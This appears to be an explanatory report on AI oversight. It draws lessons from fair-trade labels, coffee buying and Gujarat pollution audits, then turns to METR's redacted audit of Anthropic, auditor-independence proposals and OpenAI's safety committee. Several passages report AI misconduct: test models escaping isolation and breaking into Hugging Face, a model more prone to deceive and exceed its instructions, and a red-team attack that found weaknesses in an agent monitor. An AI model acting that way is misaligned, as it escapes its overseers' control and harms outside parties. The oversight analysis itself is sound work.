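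In a joint letter, Oxfam's *A letter to Sainsbury’s*, six organisations including Oxfam and Christian Aid objected that Sainsbury's had not meaningfully consulted farmers' organisations or trade unions. Sainsbury's had shown some of the six its earlier drafts, but they saw no sign that their comments had made a difference. Advisers to AI companies have also had reason to make this complaint.

It is less clear whether producers lost a way to complain. An opinion article in IBTimes UK said Fairly Traded had no independent system for settling disputes with Sainsbury's. Sainsbury's told the advertising regulator that it had set up independent grievance procedures run by a third party. Both could be true if the company added the procedures after the launch. Having a procedure would not have set Fairly Traded apart from other schemes, since all but one of the organisations IISD reviewed had one.

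### What happened to Fairly Traded

Stella Creasy, a member of parliament, complained to the Advertising Standards Authority about the scheme's name and its ethical standards. The regulator ruled that the website misled shoppers, who could easily think that "Fairly Traded" tea was part of the Fairtrade scheme. But it rejected the complaint about standards, reasoning that shoppers would expect fair prices and decent working conditions, and that the scheme had measures to provide both. It noted that the schemes might differ in independence, but thought shoppers were unlikely to know such details. A ruling like this can force a company to say that a scheme is its own, but it doesn't give the people the scheme is meant to protect any more control over it.

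Public pressure probably did more. A petition gathered more than 100,000 signatures, and campaigners protested outside Sainsbury's annual meeting in July 2017. According to The Grocer, the company then backed away from extending the scheme to products such as bananas and coffee. In 2021 it decided to move the tea to Rainforest Alliance, an independent label. One of the campaign's leaders called this a downgrade, because Rainforest Alliance didn't guarantee a minimum price that covered farmers' costs.

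Sainsbury's returned all its own-label black tea to Fairtrade in May 2025. In *Brewing a better future for tea producers* (2025), the company estimated that this would earn producers about £1 million a year in premium. The volume of Fairtrade tea sold in Britain rose by 35% that year, and the Fairtrade Foundation cites the supermarket's return as a major reason in *Fairtrade tea sales rise 35% in 2025*.

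The end of Fairly Traded is poor evidence that the scheme harmed farmers. Sainsbury's called the move to Rainforest Alliance the natural next step for a pilot, and switching was easy because most of its producers already had that certificate. The episode is better evidence that producers' influence came from having their own organisation, which let them answer the company publicly within days, and from the charities and shoppers who then took up their case.

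Christian Today's *Fairtrade hit by changes in supermarket deal* described Sainsbury's as following Cadbury, whose owner, Mondelez, runs its own cocoa programme, Cocoa Life. Both departures show a limit to producers' power in Fairtrade International. Producers hold half the votes, so they can block a change to the label's rules, but they can't stop a buyer who dislikes the rules from leaving.

### A buyer's own programme in Colombia

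A company scheme can work well for farmers without giving them a vote. In 2006 a multinational coffee buyer, which the researchers don't name, began introducing its Sustainable Quality Program in Colombia. Farmers in eligible villages could get training and seedlings. If they joined, the programme promised to buy all their coffee that met its quality requirements, at a premium of about 10%, and they could still sell to anyone else. By 2016 about 40% of more than 100,000 eligible plantations had joined.

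*Buyer-Driven Upgrading in GVCs* (Macchiavello and Miquel-Florensa, 2019) used the gradual roll-out to compare changes in eligible villages with changes elsewhere, the same difference-in-differences approach as in the Chilean forest study. It counted every farm in an eligible village, including those that hadn't joined, so the results don't depend on keener farmers choosing to take part. Eligible farmers replaced old trees, planted more coffee and produced better beans. Records from one cooperative confirmed that the programme bought all the suitable coffee its farmers offered, at the announced price.

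The size of the benefit is less certain. *Quality Upgrading in Global Supply Chains* (Macchiavello, Miquel-Florensa and colleagues, 2025) replaces the 2019 study and gives lower estimates. Surplus here means the revenue left in the Colombian part of the supply chain after production costs.

| | 2019 estimate | 2025 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Increase in surplus | 33% | 8–18% |
| Farmers' share of the increase | 56% | 36–62% |
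| Farmers' gain as a share of the original surplus | 18% | 3–11% |

The last row follows from the other two. All of these figures come from economic models of farmers' choices, whereas the Costa Rican study used incomes that households reported, so they can't show that the programme did more for farmers than Fairtrade did. But the 2019 study also found that the programme passed on more of the export premium to farmers than two labels run by non-governmental organisations in Colombia, one environmental and one social. This is further evidence that a label's sponsor is a poor guide to its quality.

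### Why paying for bean size worked

Better coffee already sold for more abroad, but the extra money didn't normally reach the farmers. Macchiavello and colleagues examined the records of an exporter outside the programme. It earned higher margins on its best beans but paid farmers the same price for all coffee that met the basic export grade. Farmers have to invest for years to produce better beans, but once they deliver the harvest, an exporter has little reason to pay extra. Farmers could foresee this, so most didn't invest.

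The multinational buyer solved the problem by setting both the price it paid the exporter and the premium the exporter had to pay farmers. Macchiavello and colleagues estimate that this requirement accounts for at least a third of the farmers' gains, and that training and other help contributed to the rest.

It helped that quality was easy to measure, because the grade depends mainly on bean size. Nearly all the beans in the top grade, Supremo, are at least 17/64 of an inch across, while the standard export grade requires only 14/64. Mills had traditionally not measured beans above the lower size, although doing so would have cost little. Once the programme paid for larger beans, farmers could tell from each sale whether they had been paid as promised, and could sell elsewhere if they hadn't.

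Farmers could not have relied on the courts, because agreements about coffee quality in Colombia are mostly unenforceable. The arrangement lasted because the buyer needed the steady supply of good coffee it was paying for, and the exporter wanted to keep the buyer. Colombia's national coffee federation, which growers control, carried out the buyer's programme with regional cooperatives, so the farmers had an organisation of their own in the supply chain even though they had no vote on the buyer's terms.

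### What this means for AI users and other affected people

The Colombian farmers could do without a vote because they could check what they received and sell their coffee elsewhere. The tea producers were in a weaker position under Fairly Traded, because Sainsbury's held money meant for them and could change the rules. A vote, control of the money and an independent way to complain matter much more to people in that position.

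People affected by AI are usually in a position more like that of the tea producers. Users can switch to another company's model, but they can't easily tell whether it is safer. Affected people who aren't users have no contract to end. For instance, the organisations whose systems Claude models entered in 2026 could not have protected themselves by choosing a different supplier.

None of the five forms of AI safety board automatically gives such people anything close to the half of the votes that producers had. Most of the boards consist of directors, trustees or appointed experts. Meta's Oversight Board comes closest in one respect, because Facebook and Instagram users can appeal to it about decisions on posts, but they don't elect its members. A company could still use a board's charter to reserve seats for users or affected groups. If one does, outsiders should check whether the groups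 choose their own representatives or the company picks them, as Sainsbury's did with its outside experts.

An AI company could also copy the Colombian programme by making narrower promises that outsiders can check, such as paying independent testers a fixed amount for each serious flaw they find. But the seriousness of a flaw is harder to grade than the quality of coffee beans, so someone other than the company would have to decide which flaws were serious.

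## Does it matter who chooses, pays and informs the auditor?

It can matter a great deal. In the Indian state of Gujarat, pollution auditors became far more truthful once the plants they inspected no longer chose or paid them and other inspectors re-checked their work. AI companies still choose their outside evaluators and have a lot of influence over what those evaluators may see and publish. The nonprofit METR examined Anthropic in 2026 without taking payment from the company, and published criticism of it. But outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion, because Anthropic withheld from the public most of the evidence METR found most informative.

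### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Gujarat requires its more polluting plants to commission a yearly audit from an outside firm and send the results to the state regulator. Before the experiment, each plant chose and paid its own auditor, much as a fishery hires its own certifier. An auditor who reported illegal pollution could expect to lose the client, and a plant could look for a firm willing to pass it.

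Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly divided 473 plants into two groups. The control group kept the old system. For the other 233 plants, the rules changed in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee, so the plant could neither bargain over it nor withhold it.
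- Independent technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings came close to the repeat measurements.

Auditors in the control group, who worked under the old system, reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the dust and soot in chimney smoke. Repeat measurements showed that 59% did, so at least 52 out of every 100 plants got a false pass. The auditors' readings also clustered just below the legal limit. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors on both sides of it, so many auditors had probably adjusted their readings or made them up.

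Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the limit. Some firms audited plants in both groups at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the new rules applied. The improvement therefore came from the incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, which would move a typical plant from the median to about the 42nd percentile. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk from an honest report because the regulator could shut them down. In 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment for its regular audits.

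The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without repeat measurements. It also helped that a second inspector could measure the same chimney with the same instrument. Few questions about AI safety can be checked so directly.

### Who finds fewer violations in factories

Auditors who inspect working conditions for global brands face similar incentives. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed audits by a single large auditing firm. According to Human Rights Watch, the data covered 16,795 audits of 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2006.

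Auditors found fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also found fewer when members of the team had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men. One firm did all the audits, so a buyer could not have learned about these differences from the firm's name or methods.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because nobody knew how many violations there were, whereas the Gujarat researchers could compare the reports with the truth. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the others, and a team on its second visit may find fewer violations because the factory has fixed those found on the first. But the result on payment fits what happened in Gujarat.

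Brands do not always pay the auditors themselves. Human Rights Watch cites a 2021 study of a supplier to 70 brands, in which the brand made the factory pay in nearly half of cases. An audit cost between $645 and $3,700, so the brands saved fairly small sums.

The findings on familiarity and experience have conflicting implications for AI audits. Few people know enough about frontier models to audit one, and they learn by returning to the same companies. METR published at least eight reviews or tests of Anthropic's models, reports and systems between October 2025 and November 2026. An organisation in that position can rotate the individuals who deal with each company without losing its expertise.

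### What METR saw at Anthropic

*An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, October 2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic argued that outside evaluators should see material relevant to its safety work and publish evidence and conclusions, because it could not publish everything itself without helping malicious actors or competitors. Among other things, it expected evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate.

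By then METR had spent two months studying how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters for safety because a company whose models help build their successors may leave people less time to notice and fix problems. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

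METR saw a good deal that companies normally keep secret. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list, which includes data on training runs and computing power, test scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. But METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic could also decline individual requests.

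Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI accounted for around 80% of the acceleration.

The public part of the case uses a score that combines many benchmarks. By that measure, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. The public evidence is therefore compatible with a large acceleration or with hardly any. METR's greater confidence rested partly on evidence it could not show.

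Later reports of the result left out much of the uncertainty. In its opening summary, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that the result was limited to well-specified tasks.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company used this right to redact a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could still freely share its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic's stated reason was that the information could accelerate other AI developers. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks.

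The British parliament's business committee asked for the full version. On 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused, but accepted that the redactions made it "hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, arguing that reasons for not publishing material did not justify refusing to share it with a parliamentary committee in confidence, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December.

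Byrne's distinction is a good one. Anthropic's worry about competitors is plausible, and a reader who fears a race between AI companies may want Anthropic to keep these details secret. That worry justifies withholding them from the public, but it is a weaker reason for refusing a small group that agrees to keep them confidential, though every extra reader adds some risk of a leak. A second evaluator could also examine the same evidence under METR's terms and publish whether it agreed, which would be the nearest equivalent to Gujarat's repeat measurements.

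The table compares METR's position with that of the Gujarat auditors.

| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random | Anthropic |
| Who paid | The plant | A central pool | METR, with free use of Anthropic's models |
| Where the evidence came from | The auditor's own measurements | The auditor's own measurements | Mostly Anthropic's records and staff |
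| Who re-checked | No one routinely | Independent technical staff | No one |
| Who controlled the report | The auditor, who might lose the client | The auditor | METR, except for what Anthropic redacted |

METR is more financially independent than the old Gujarat auditors were. It reported in its *Updates* that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so it doesn't need fees from Anthropic. But it does need access to frontier models, which only the companies can give. An evaluator without that access loses much of its reason to exist, so a company can put pressure on it without paying it anything. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access. It is less exposed than an evaluator that relies on one company, since OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have also given it access.

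An evaluator depends less on a company's records if it can produce its own evidence. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking part of the system Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses. A successful attack is evidence of a weakness regardless of how the company's documents describe the system. This kind of testing can answer questions such as whether a safeguard can be beaten, but not how fast research is progressing.

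### METR's criticism of Anthropic's own reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports on how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. METR reviewed the section on automated research in the February 2026 report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR (2026) objected in particular to Anthropic's use of a staff survey, which provided little evidence about the overall risk because its sample was small and its questions were coarse.

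The August report raised a different problem. In the public version, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. Brinsa describes the private version, which METR read, as less certain. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that an overall speed-up above two seemed plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

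METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low. It also considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed its early warning threshold, although the public report implied it had not. On 10 November, five days after the review, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic cited what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones, so it is unclear whether METR's review contributed.

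An outsider could not have found this discrepancy, because it was between a public document and a private one. This is probably the clearest benefit of METR's access. Even an evaluator that can't publish the evidence can compare a company's public statements with its internal documents.

### What an outsider can learn from such an audit

Redactions are less damaging when the evaluator is allowed to say how much they matter. METR's agreement let it disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether a finding depended significantly on the missing material. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, stated that, apart from the exceptions it noted, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. The warning in November is more informative because METR had given a largely clean statement in the spring.

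A company can also limit an audit by dropping part of it before there are any findings to redact. Midway through the autumn study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had not yet reached a conclusion, so there is no finding for a committee or a second evaluator to ask to see. METR reported that the check had been planned and dropped, but if its contract had forbidden this, outsiders would not have known to ask about it.

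Published criticism is evidence that an evaluator can report what it finds. Suppose that an outsider gives even odds that a particular evaluator is free to do so. A free evaluator publishes serious criticism in 60% of its reviews and a dependent one in 15%. (These figures are only an illustration.) After one critical review, the chance that the evaluator is free rises to

0.60 / (0.60 + 0.15) = 80%.

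But a company that wants to look well supervised may tolerate criticism that does it little harm. If dependent evaluators publish mild criticism in 45% of reviews, a mildly critical review raises the estimate only to 57%. So it helps to ask whether the company would have preferred the evaluator to keep quiet.

METR's headline finding, that research is accelerating, is not especially strong evidence by this standard because it fits Anthropic's public message. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already called in September for the industry to slow down, and White wrote that Anthropic broadly agreed with the report. The disclosures about the dropped check and the gap between the public and private reports are better evidence, because they reflect badly on Anthropic in ways that aren't needed to support that message.

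None of this shows that METR can constrain Anthropic. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, September 2026) argues that it can't, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic couldn't revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

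METR's later work answers part of this. During the autumn study, it disclosed that one team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that person's work. METR has also published criticism, which makes it hard to argue that friendship has kept it quiet. But disclosure doesn't remove a conflict, and two and a half people working for eleven weeks is little more than half a year of one person's time, which is small for a study of a large company. The objection about authority also still holds, because METR had no power to make Anthropic restore the dropped check. METR itself said that the practices it used in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, would not withstand a developer trying to game them.

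### Proposals to make auditors less dependent

Reformers have proposed deeper audits, state licences for auditors and common funds to pay them. The table sets out what each would change.

| | Who pays | Who selects the auditor | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance levels | Can be the company | Can be the company | Depends on the audit contract |
| Licensed verification organisations | The company | The company, from those the state has licensed | The organisation reports to the state |
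| Pooled funding | All companies, through a common fund | A separate body, possibly at random | The auditor, on terms that body sets |

**Assurance levels.** The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by former OpenAI policy researcher Miles Brundage, promotes independent audits of AI companies. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage and 47 co-authors, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, ranging from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous checks that would hold up even if the company tried to deceive the auditor. The Decoder describes level 1 as roughly current practice, with limited testing and restricted access, and level 4 as "treaty-grade". The paper recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.

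The levels mainly address what the auditor knows. They would let a customer or insurer ask for "a level 2 audit" and know roughly how much confidence it justified, whereas today "independent audit" could mean almost anything. They do less about who chooses and pays the auditor. If level 1 is close to current practice, a company can reach it with an auditor it selects and pays. A deep audit is harder to fake, but the company can still decline to rehire a critical auditor.

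The main objection is that nobody yet knows how to audit the most serious risks. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that training may just teach models to do well on the tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, wants companies to publish their evidence so that other researchers can debate it and develop standards. Otherwise the public has to trust an auditor's judgement on questions where experts disagree.

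Defenders of the levels can reply that many useful checks don't need a mature science. An auditor can establish how a company divided its computing power or whether its monitoring was switched on. This argument is much weaker for claims that a model is safe. For those claims, Cotra's case for publication seems stronger, although Anthropic's redactions six weeks later showed how much evidence a company may be unwilling to publish. Deeper access also creates more ways for secrets to leak. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key to public models, though it believes the attackers reached no sensitive information.

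**State-licensed verification organisations.** In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed that governments license private regulators and require AI companies to buy their services. The nonprofit Fathom promotes a related idea, "independent verification organisations", in which the state sets the outcomes it wants and licenses organisations that can check for them, and companies choose among the licensed ones. California's SB 813, a 2025 bill, would have created such a system. Its original version offered certified developers a defence against some lawsuits, which gave them a reason to take part.

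Companies may choose the most lenient organisation, as plants did in Gujarat. Because there are so few frontier developers, each client would also provide a large share of an organisation's income. If six companies paid equal fees to one organisation, displeasing any of them would put about 17% of its revenue at risk. A legal defence makes leniency more harmful, because people injured by an AI system could then find it harder to win compensation.

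Supporters answer that the state can withdraw the licence of an organisation that passes unsafe companies. The state would then act as the accreditor does in a certification scheme, a role that is missing from the White House accord. This would work only if the state repeated some of the checks itself, since a regulator that read only the organisations' own reports would be misled by the same false passes as everyone else. California did not pass the bill in 2025, and no US state had enacted such a licensing system by the end of that year.

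**Pooled funding.** AI companies could pay into a common fund, as in Gujarat, and a separate body could choose and pay the auditors. No company could then reward a lenient auditor or dismiss a strict one. A compulsory levy would be stronger than voluntary payments, because a company could not leave the fund in protest. If a board of AI companies ran the fund, auditors would not depend on any single company but would still depend on the companies as a group. The same problem arises when a joint industry body decides which auditors are qualified.

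Critics of this approach argue that auditors have less reason to do good work if it can't win them clients, and that random assignment could send an unqualified team to a company with unusually complex systems. Gujarat addressed the first problem by paying auditors for accuracy. That would be harder with AI audits, because often nobody knows the right answer. The body could instead choose auditors by their record, including whether they found problems that later came to light.

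The United States considered a similar reform after the 2008 financial crisis. Issuers of securities had chosen and paid the credit rating agencies, which gave high ratings to bad securities. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign agencies to new securities. The final law, the Dodd–Frank Act, required the Securities and Exchange Commission to study the idea first, and the commission never put an assignment system in place. Agencies and issuers both had an interest in keeping the existing arrangement, and AI companies and the auditors they hire may have a similar interest.

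Existing AI rules let the company choose its auditor. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but doesn't require them to use any. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies may sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, calls for independent outside evaluation of the riskiest models in most cases. The developer appoints the evaluator. The six companies in the White House accord will also hire their own auditors.

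## Can an AI safety board stop a release?

A safety board can stop a release if it has the legal power to do so and finds out in time. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has that power on paper, and its chair testified in May 2026 that it had formally requested a delay twice. OpenAI has not publicly named the models involved. The company held back two models later in 2026, but its own account of the first delay and press reports of the second don't mention the committee, so it is unclear from them whether the committee had any influence.

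### From seeing information to vetoing a release

The table orders a board's possible decision rights from weakest to strongest.

| Decision right | What the board can do | Public document that would prove it |
|---|---|---|
| See information | Get test results and incident reports before a decision | A charter or contract listing what the company must supply, and by when |
| Advise | Give an opinion that the company may ignore | A charter clause requiring the company to consult the board before a launch |
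| Publish | Tell the public what it thinks | A clause letting the board publish without the company's consent |
| Delay | Hold up a launch for a fixed time or until the company meets a condition | A charter or board resolution stating who can start a delay and who can end it |
| Veto | Stop a launch for good | A binding legal document that makes the board's approval necessary and allows no override |

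An announcement on the company's website is weaker proof than any of these, because the company can rewrite it without anyone's agreement.

A board with one of the stronger rights may lack some of the weaker ones. OpenAI's committee can halt a release, but OpenAI has no known duty to publish the committee's decisions. OpenAI also has a well-being council, which only advises. Meta's Oversight Board publicly tracks how Meta responds to its recommendations, which Meta is free to reject, as one of the board's founding members explains in Just Security's *AI Needs Accountability. We Can’t Rely on Companies and Governments Alone*.

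Whether the power to delay a release amounts to a veto depends largely on who can end the delay. OpenAI's committee gained authority in 2024 to delay a release "until safety concerns are addressed". If the committee decides when that has happened, it can hold a model back indefinitely, but if management decides, management could end the delay the same day.

A board's power to stop a release also depends on whether the company needs the board's approval to launch or may launch unless the board objects. A board that lacks the time or information to decide holds up the launch under the first rule but lets it through under the second.

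### How OpenAI's committee gained its powers

When OpenAI created the committee in May 2024, four directors led it: Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman and the chief executive, Sam Altman (OpenAI, 2024). Five of OpenAI's technical and policy staff also sat on it. The committee could only make recommendations to the full board of directors, so Altman was helping to advise the board on the safety of projects he managed. Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general, joined in June.

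In September 2024 Altman left the committee, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman stayed. OpenAI wrote that the committee would be briefed by company leaders on safety evaluations for major releases and would oversee launches "along with the full board", including by delaying them. This wording leaves unclear whether the committee could delay a launch if the rest of the board disagreed.

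The committee's powers then became part of a negotiation with two states. A nonprofit controlled OpenAI's business, and in 2025 OpenAI wanted to turn the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. State attorneys general supervise charities, so OpenAI needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. In October 2025, both agreed not to object if OpenAI met certain conditions.

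Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), which OpenAI signed, the committee "has and will continue to have the authority to require mitigation measures". These can include "halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model is within OpenAI's risk limits. Delaware News (2025) describes the same power among the Delaware attorney general's terms.

The part about thresholds is important because OpenAI uses its own policy, the Preparedness Framework, to decide whether a model is safe enough to release. Because of that part, the committee can now stop a model that has passed the policy's tests. Without it, OpenAI could have told the committee that there was nothing left to discuss once a model had passed.

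The memorandum also has provisions that support this power:

- The committee belongs to the nonprofit. The business and the nonprofit must sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the business's actions on safety and security, and OpenAI must send California the contract and any material amendments.
- On safety and security issues, the business's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the financial interests of shareholders.
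- The committee's chair may not be a director of the business, but can attend all its board and committee meetings.
- OpenAI must notify California before making material changes to the committee's authority.

In an Associated Press interview that Fortune (2025) republished, Kolter said that the agreements largely confirmed powers the committee already had. The memorandum supports this by describing the approval right as consistent with existing practice. The agreements mainly made those powers harder for OpenAI to take away. Previously, the board of directors could probably have rewritten the committee's role by itself. Now the memorandum can end only if California and OpenAI both consent in writing, and a San Francisco court would hear any dispute about it.

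### What the agreements leave open

OpenAI would probably breach the memorandum if it abolished the committee's power to halt releases. A subtler change, such as narrowing the definition of a safety issue, might require only notice. The memorandum doesn't give California a right to approve changes to the committee's authority.

The public doesn't know how OpenAI defines a safety issue. Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, points out that OpenAI has not published the contract containing the approval right or described how it interprets "safety and security". The Just Security article criticizes the committee for not preventing OpenAI from adding mental health features to ChatGPT despite calls for caution. The committee may have approved the features, or OpenAI may have treated them as an ordinary product decision outside the committee's remit. Outsiders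 can't tell which without the contract.

The committee's right to information also has a gap. Its chair receives everything the business regularly shares with its own board, and anything else it shares with that board about AI safety. If managers don't tell their board about a problem, the memorandum doesn't require them to tell the chair. The committee can still ask questions, but it may not know to ask about that problem.

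The committee's membership may also make it reluctant to act. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, another critical assessment, nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors also sat on the board of the business by late October 2026. The other two were on the committee, but D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman sat on both boards. Tyler Whitmer, a lawyer and one of the critics behind Not For Private Gain, says in 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI* that he thinks the committee has real power but may lack the will to use it.

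### What the committee is known to have done

In the 2025 Associated Press interview, Kolter declined to say whether the committee had ever halted a release, citing confidentiality. In May 2026, he testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain quotes, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay". He said the committee had also delayed models on many other occasions by asking for information or more data before its final review, and that the company had not pushed back when the committee used its authority.

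Kolter's court testimony is the best public evidence that the committee affects releases. A false statement carries more risk in court than in an interview. But Kolter didn't say which models the committee delayed, for how long, or what OpenAI changed before releasing them. Managers didn't push back, but that may be because they accept that the committee has the final word or because its requests were too minor to oppose.

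A harder case emerged that summer, when OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that models in a test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Not For Private Gain reconstructs the preceding weeks from OpenAI's reports and press coverage. OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to the test on 27 June but advised that there was no need to stop it. On 4 July the models crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own models were responsible.

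OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation, but has not disclosed whether anyone told the committee about the earlier warnings. The power to halt a release would not have helped directly, because OpenAI had not released the models. The committee also oversees model development, so it could perhaps have demanded stricter isolation or a pause in testing. But it would have had to know about the problem in June or early July, so whether the committee was informed matters at least as much here as whether it could veto a release.

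OpenAI then slowed down its next major model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the "critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework. The framework required OpenAI to slow development until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the company had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and held back certain larger training runs for longer. It describes the new safeguards in detail but does not mention the committee. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026).

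Less than a month later, OpenAI held back the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, reported that the model was more likely than earlier ones to deceive and to exceed its instructions. Jackson gave OpenAI credit for the "seemingly unilateral decision" but argued that a private company should not be the one making it.

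These delays are good evidence that OpenAI sometimes holds back a model, but they don't establish whether the committee had any part in it. The committee may have insisted on both delays in private, or OpenAI's staff may have decided first, leaving the committee nothing to stop. OpenAI also had other reasons to be cautious in public, since the second announcement came a day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House.

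Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results" (Christiano, 2026, *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*). Outsiders can't yet judge the committee that way. The memorandum requires the business to report publicly on its progress towards its mission at least once a year, but not to describe what the committee did. Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had not published its first report by early September 2026.

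### How Microsoft bypassed a joint board

Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review new models for major risks before release. In the New York Times article *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* (Roose, 2024), former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said he had been told that in 2022 Microsoft tested a version of its Bing search engine in India without the board's approval. Some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released. Kokotajlo said the board learned about the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and then did nothing to stop a wider launch.

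Microsoft first denied that the test had used any OpenAI model. It later acknowledged that some of the results came from an early version of GPT-4 and that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand, but said the board approved it afterwards. Both sides therefore came to agree that real users had received answers from the model before the board reviewed the test.

OpenAI's directors had trouble finding out what the joint board had approved. Hagey (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *The Secrets and Misdirection Behind Sam Altman's Firing From OpenAI* that Altman told the directors in late 2022 that the joint board had cleared three changes to GPT-4. Helen Toner, then a director, asked for proof and found that it had cleared only one. The directors learned about the Indian test from an employee, after a long board meeting in which Altman had not mentioned it.

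A right of approval does little to constrain a company unless someone compares its launches with the board's approvals. The charter also has to define "release". A company could call a trial with thousands of users a "test" and so avoid review by a board that reviews only "releases". An outsider should look for a definition that covers limited trials and preferably internal use, since the Hugging Face attack began inside OpenAI.

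### Google DeepMind's internal councils

Google DeepMind has two relevant internal bodies. Its Responsibility and Safety Council reviews projects against Google's AI principles and recommends whether to develop or release a model, and on what conditions. Its AGI Safety Council focuses on extreme risks from artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work. According to *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Google DeepMind, 2025), chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim and senior director Helen King co-chaired the first council, and co-founder Shane Legg led the second.

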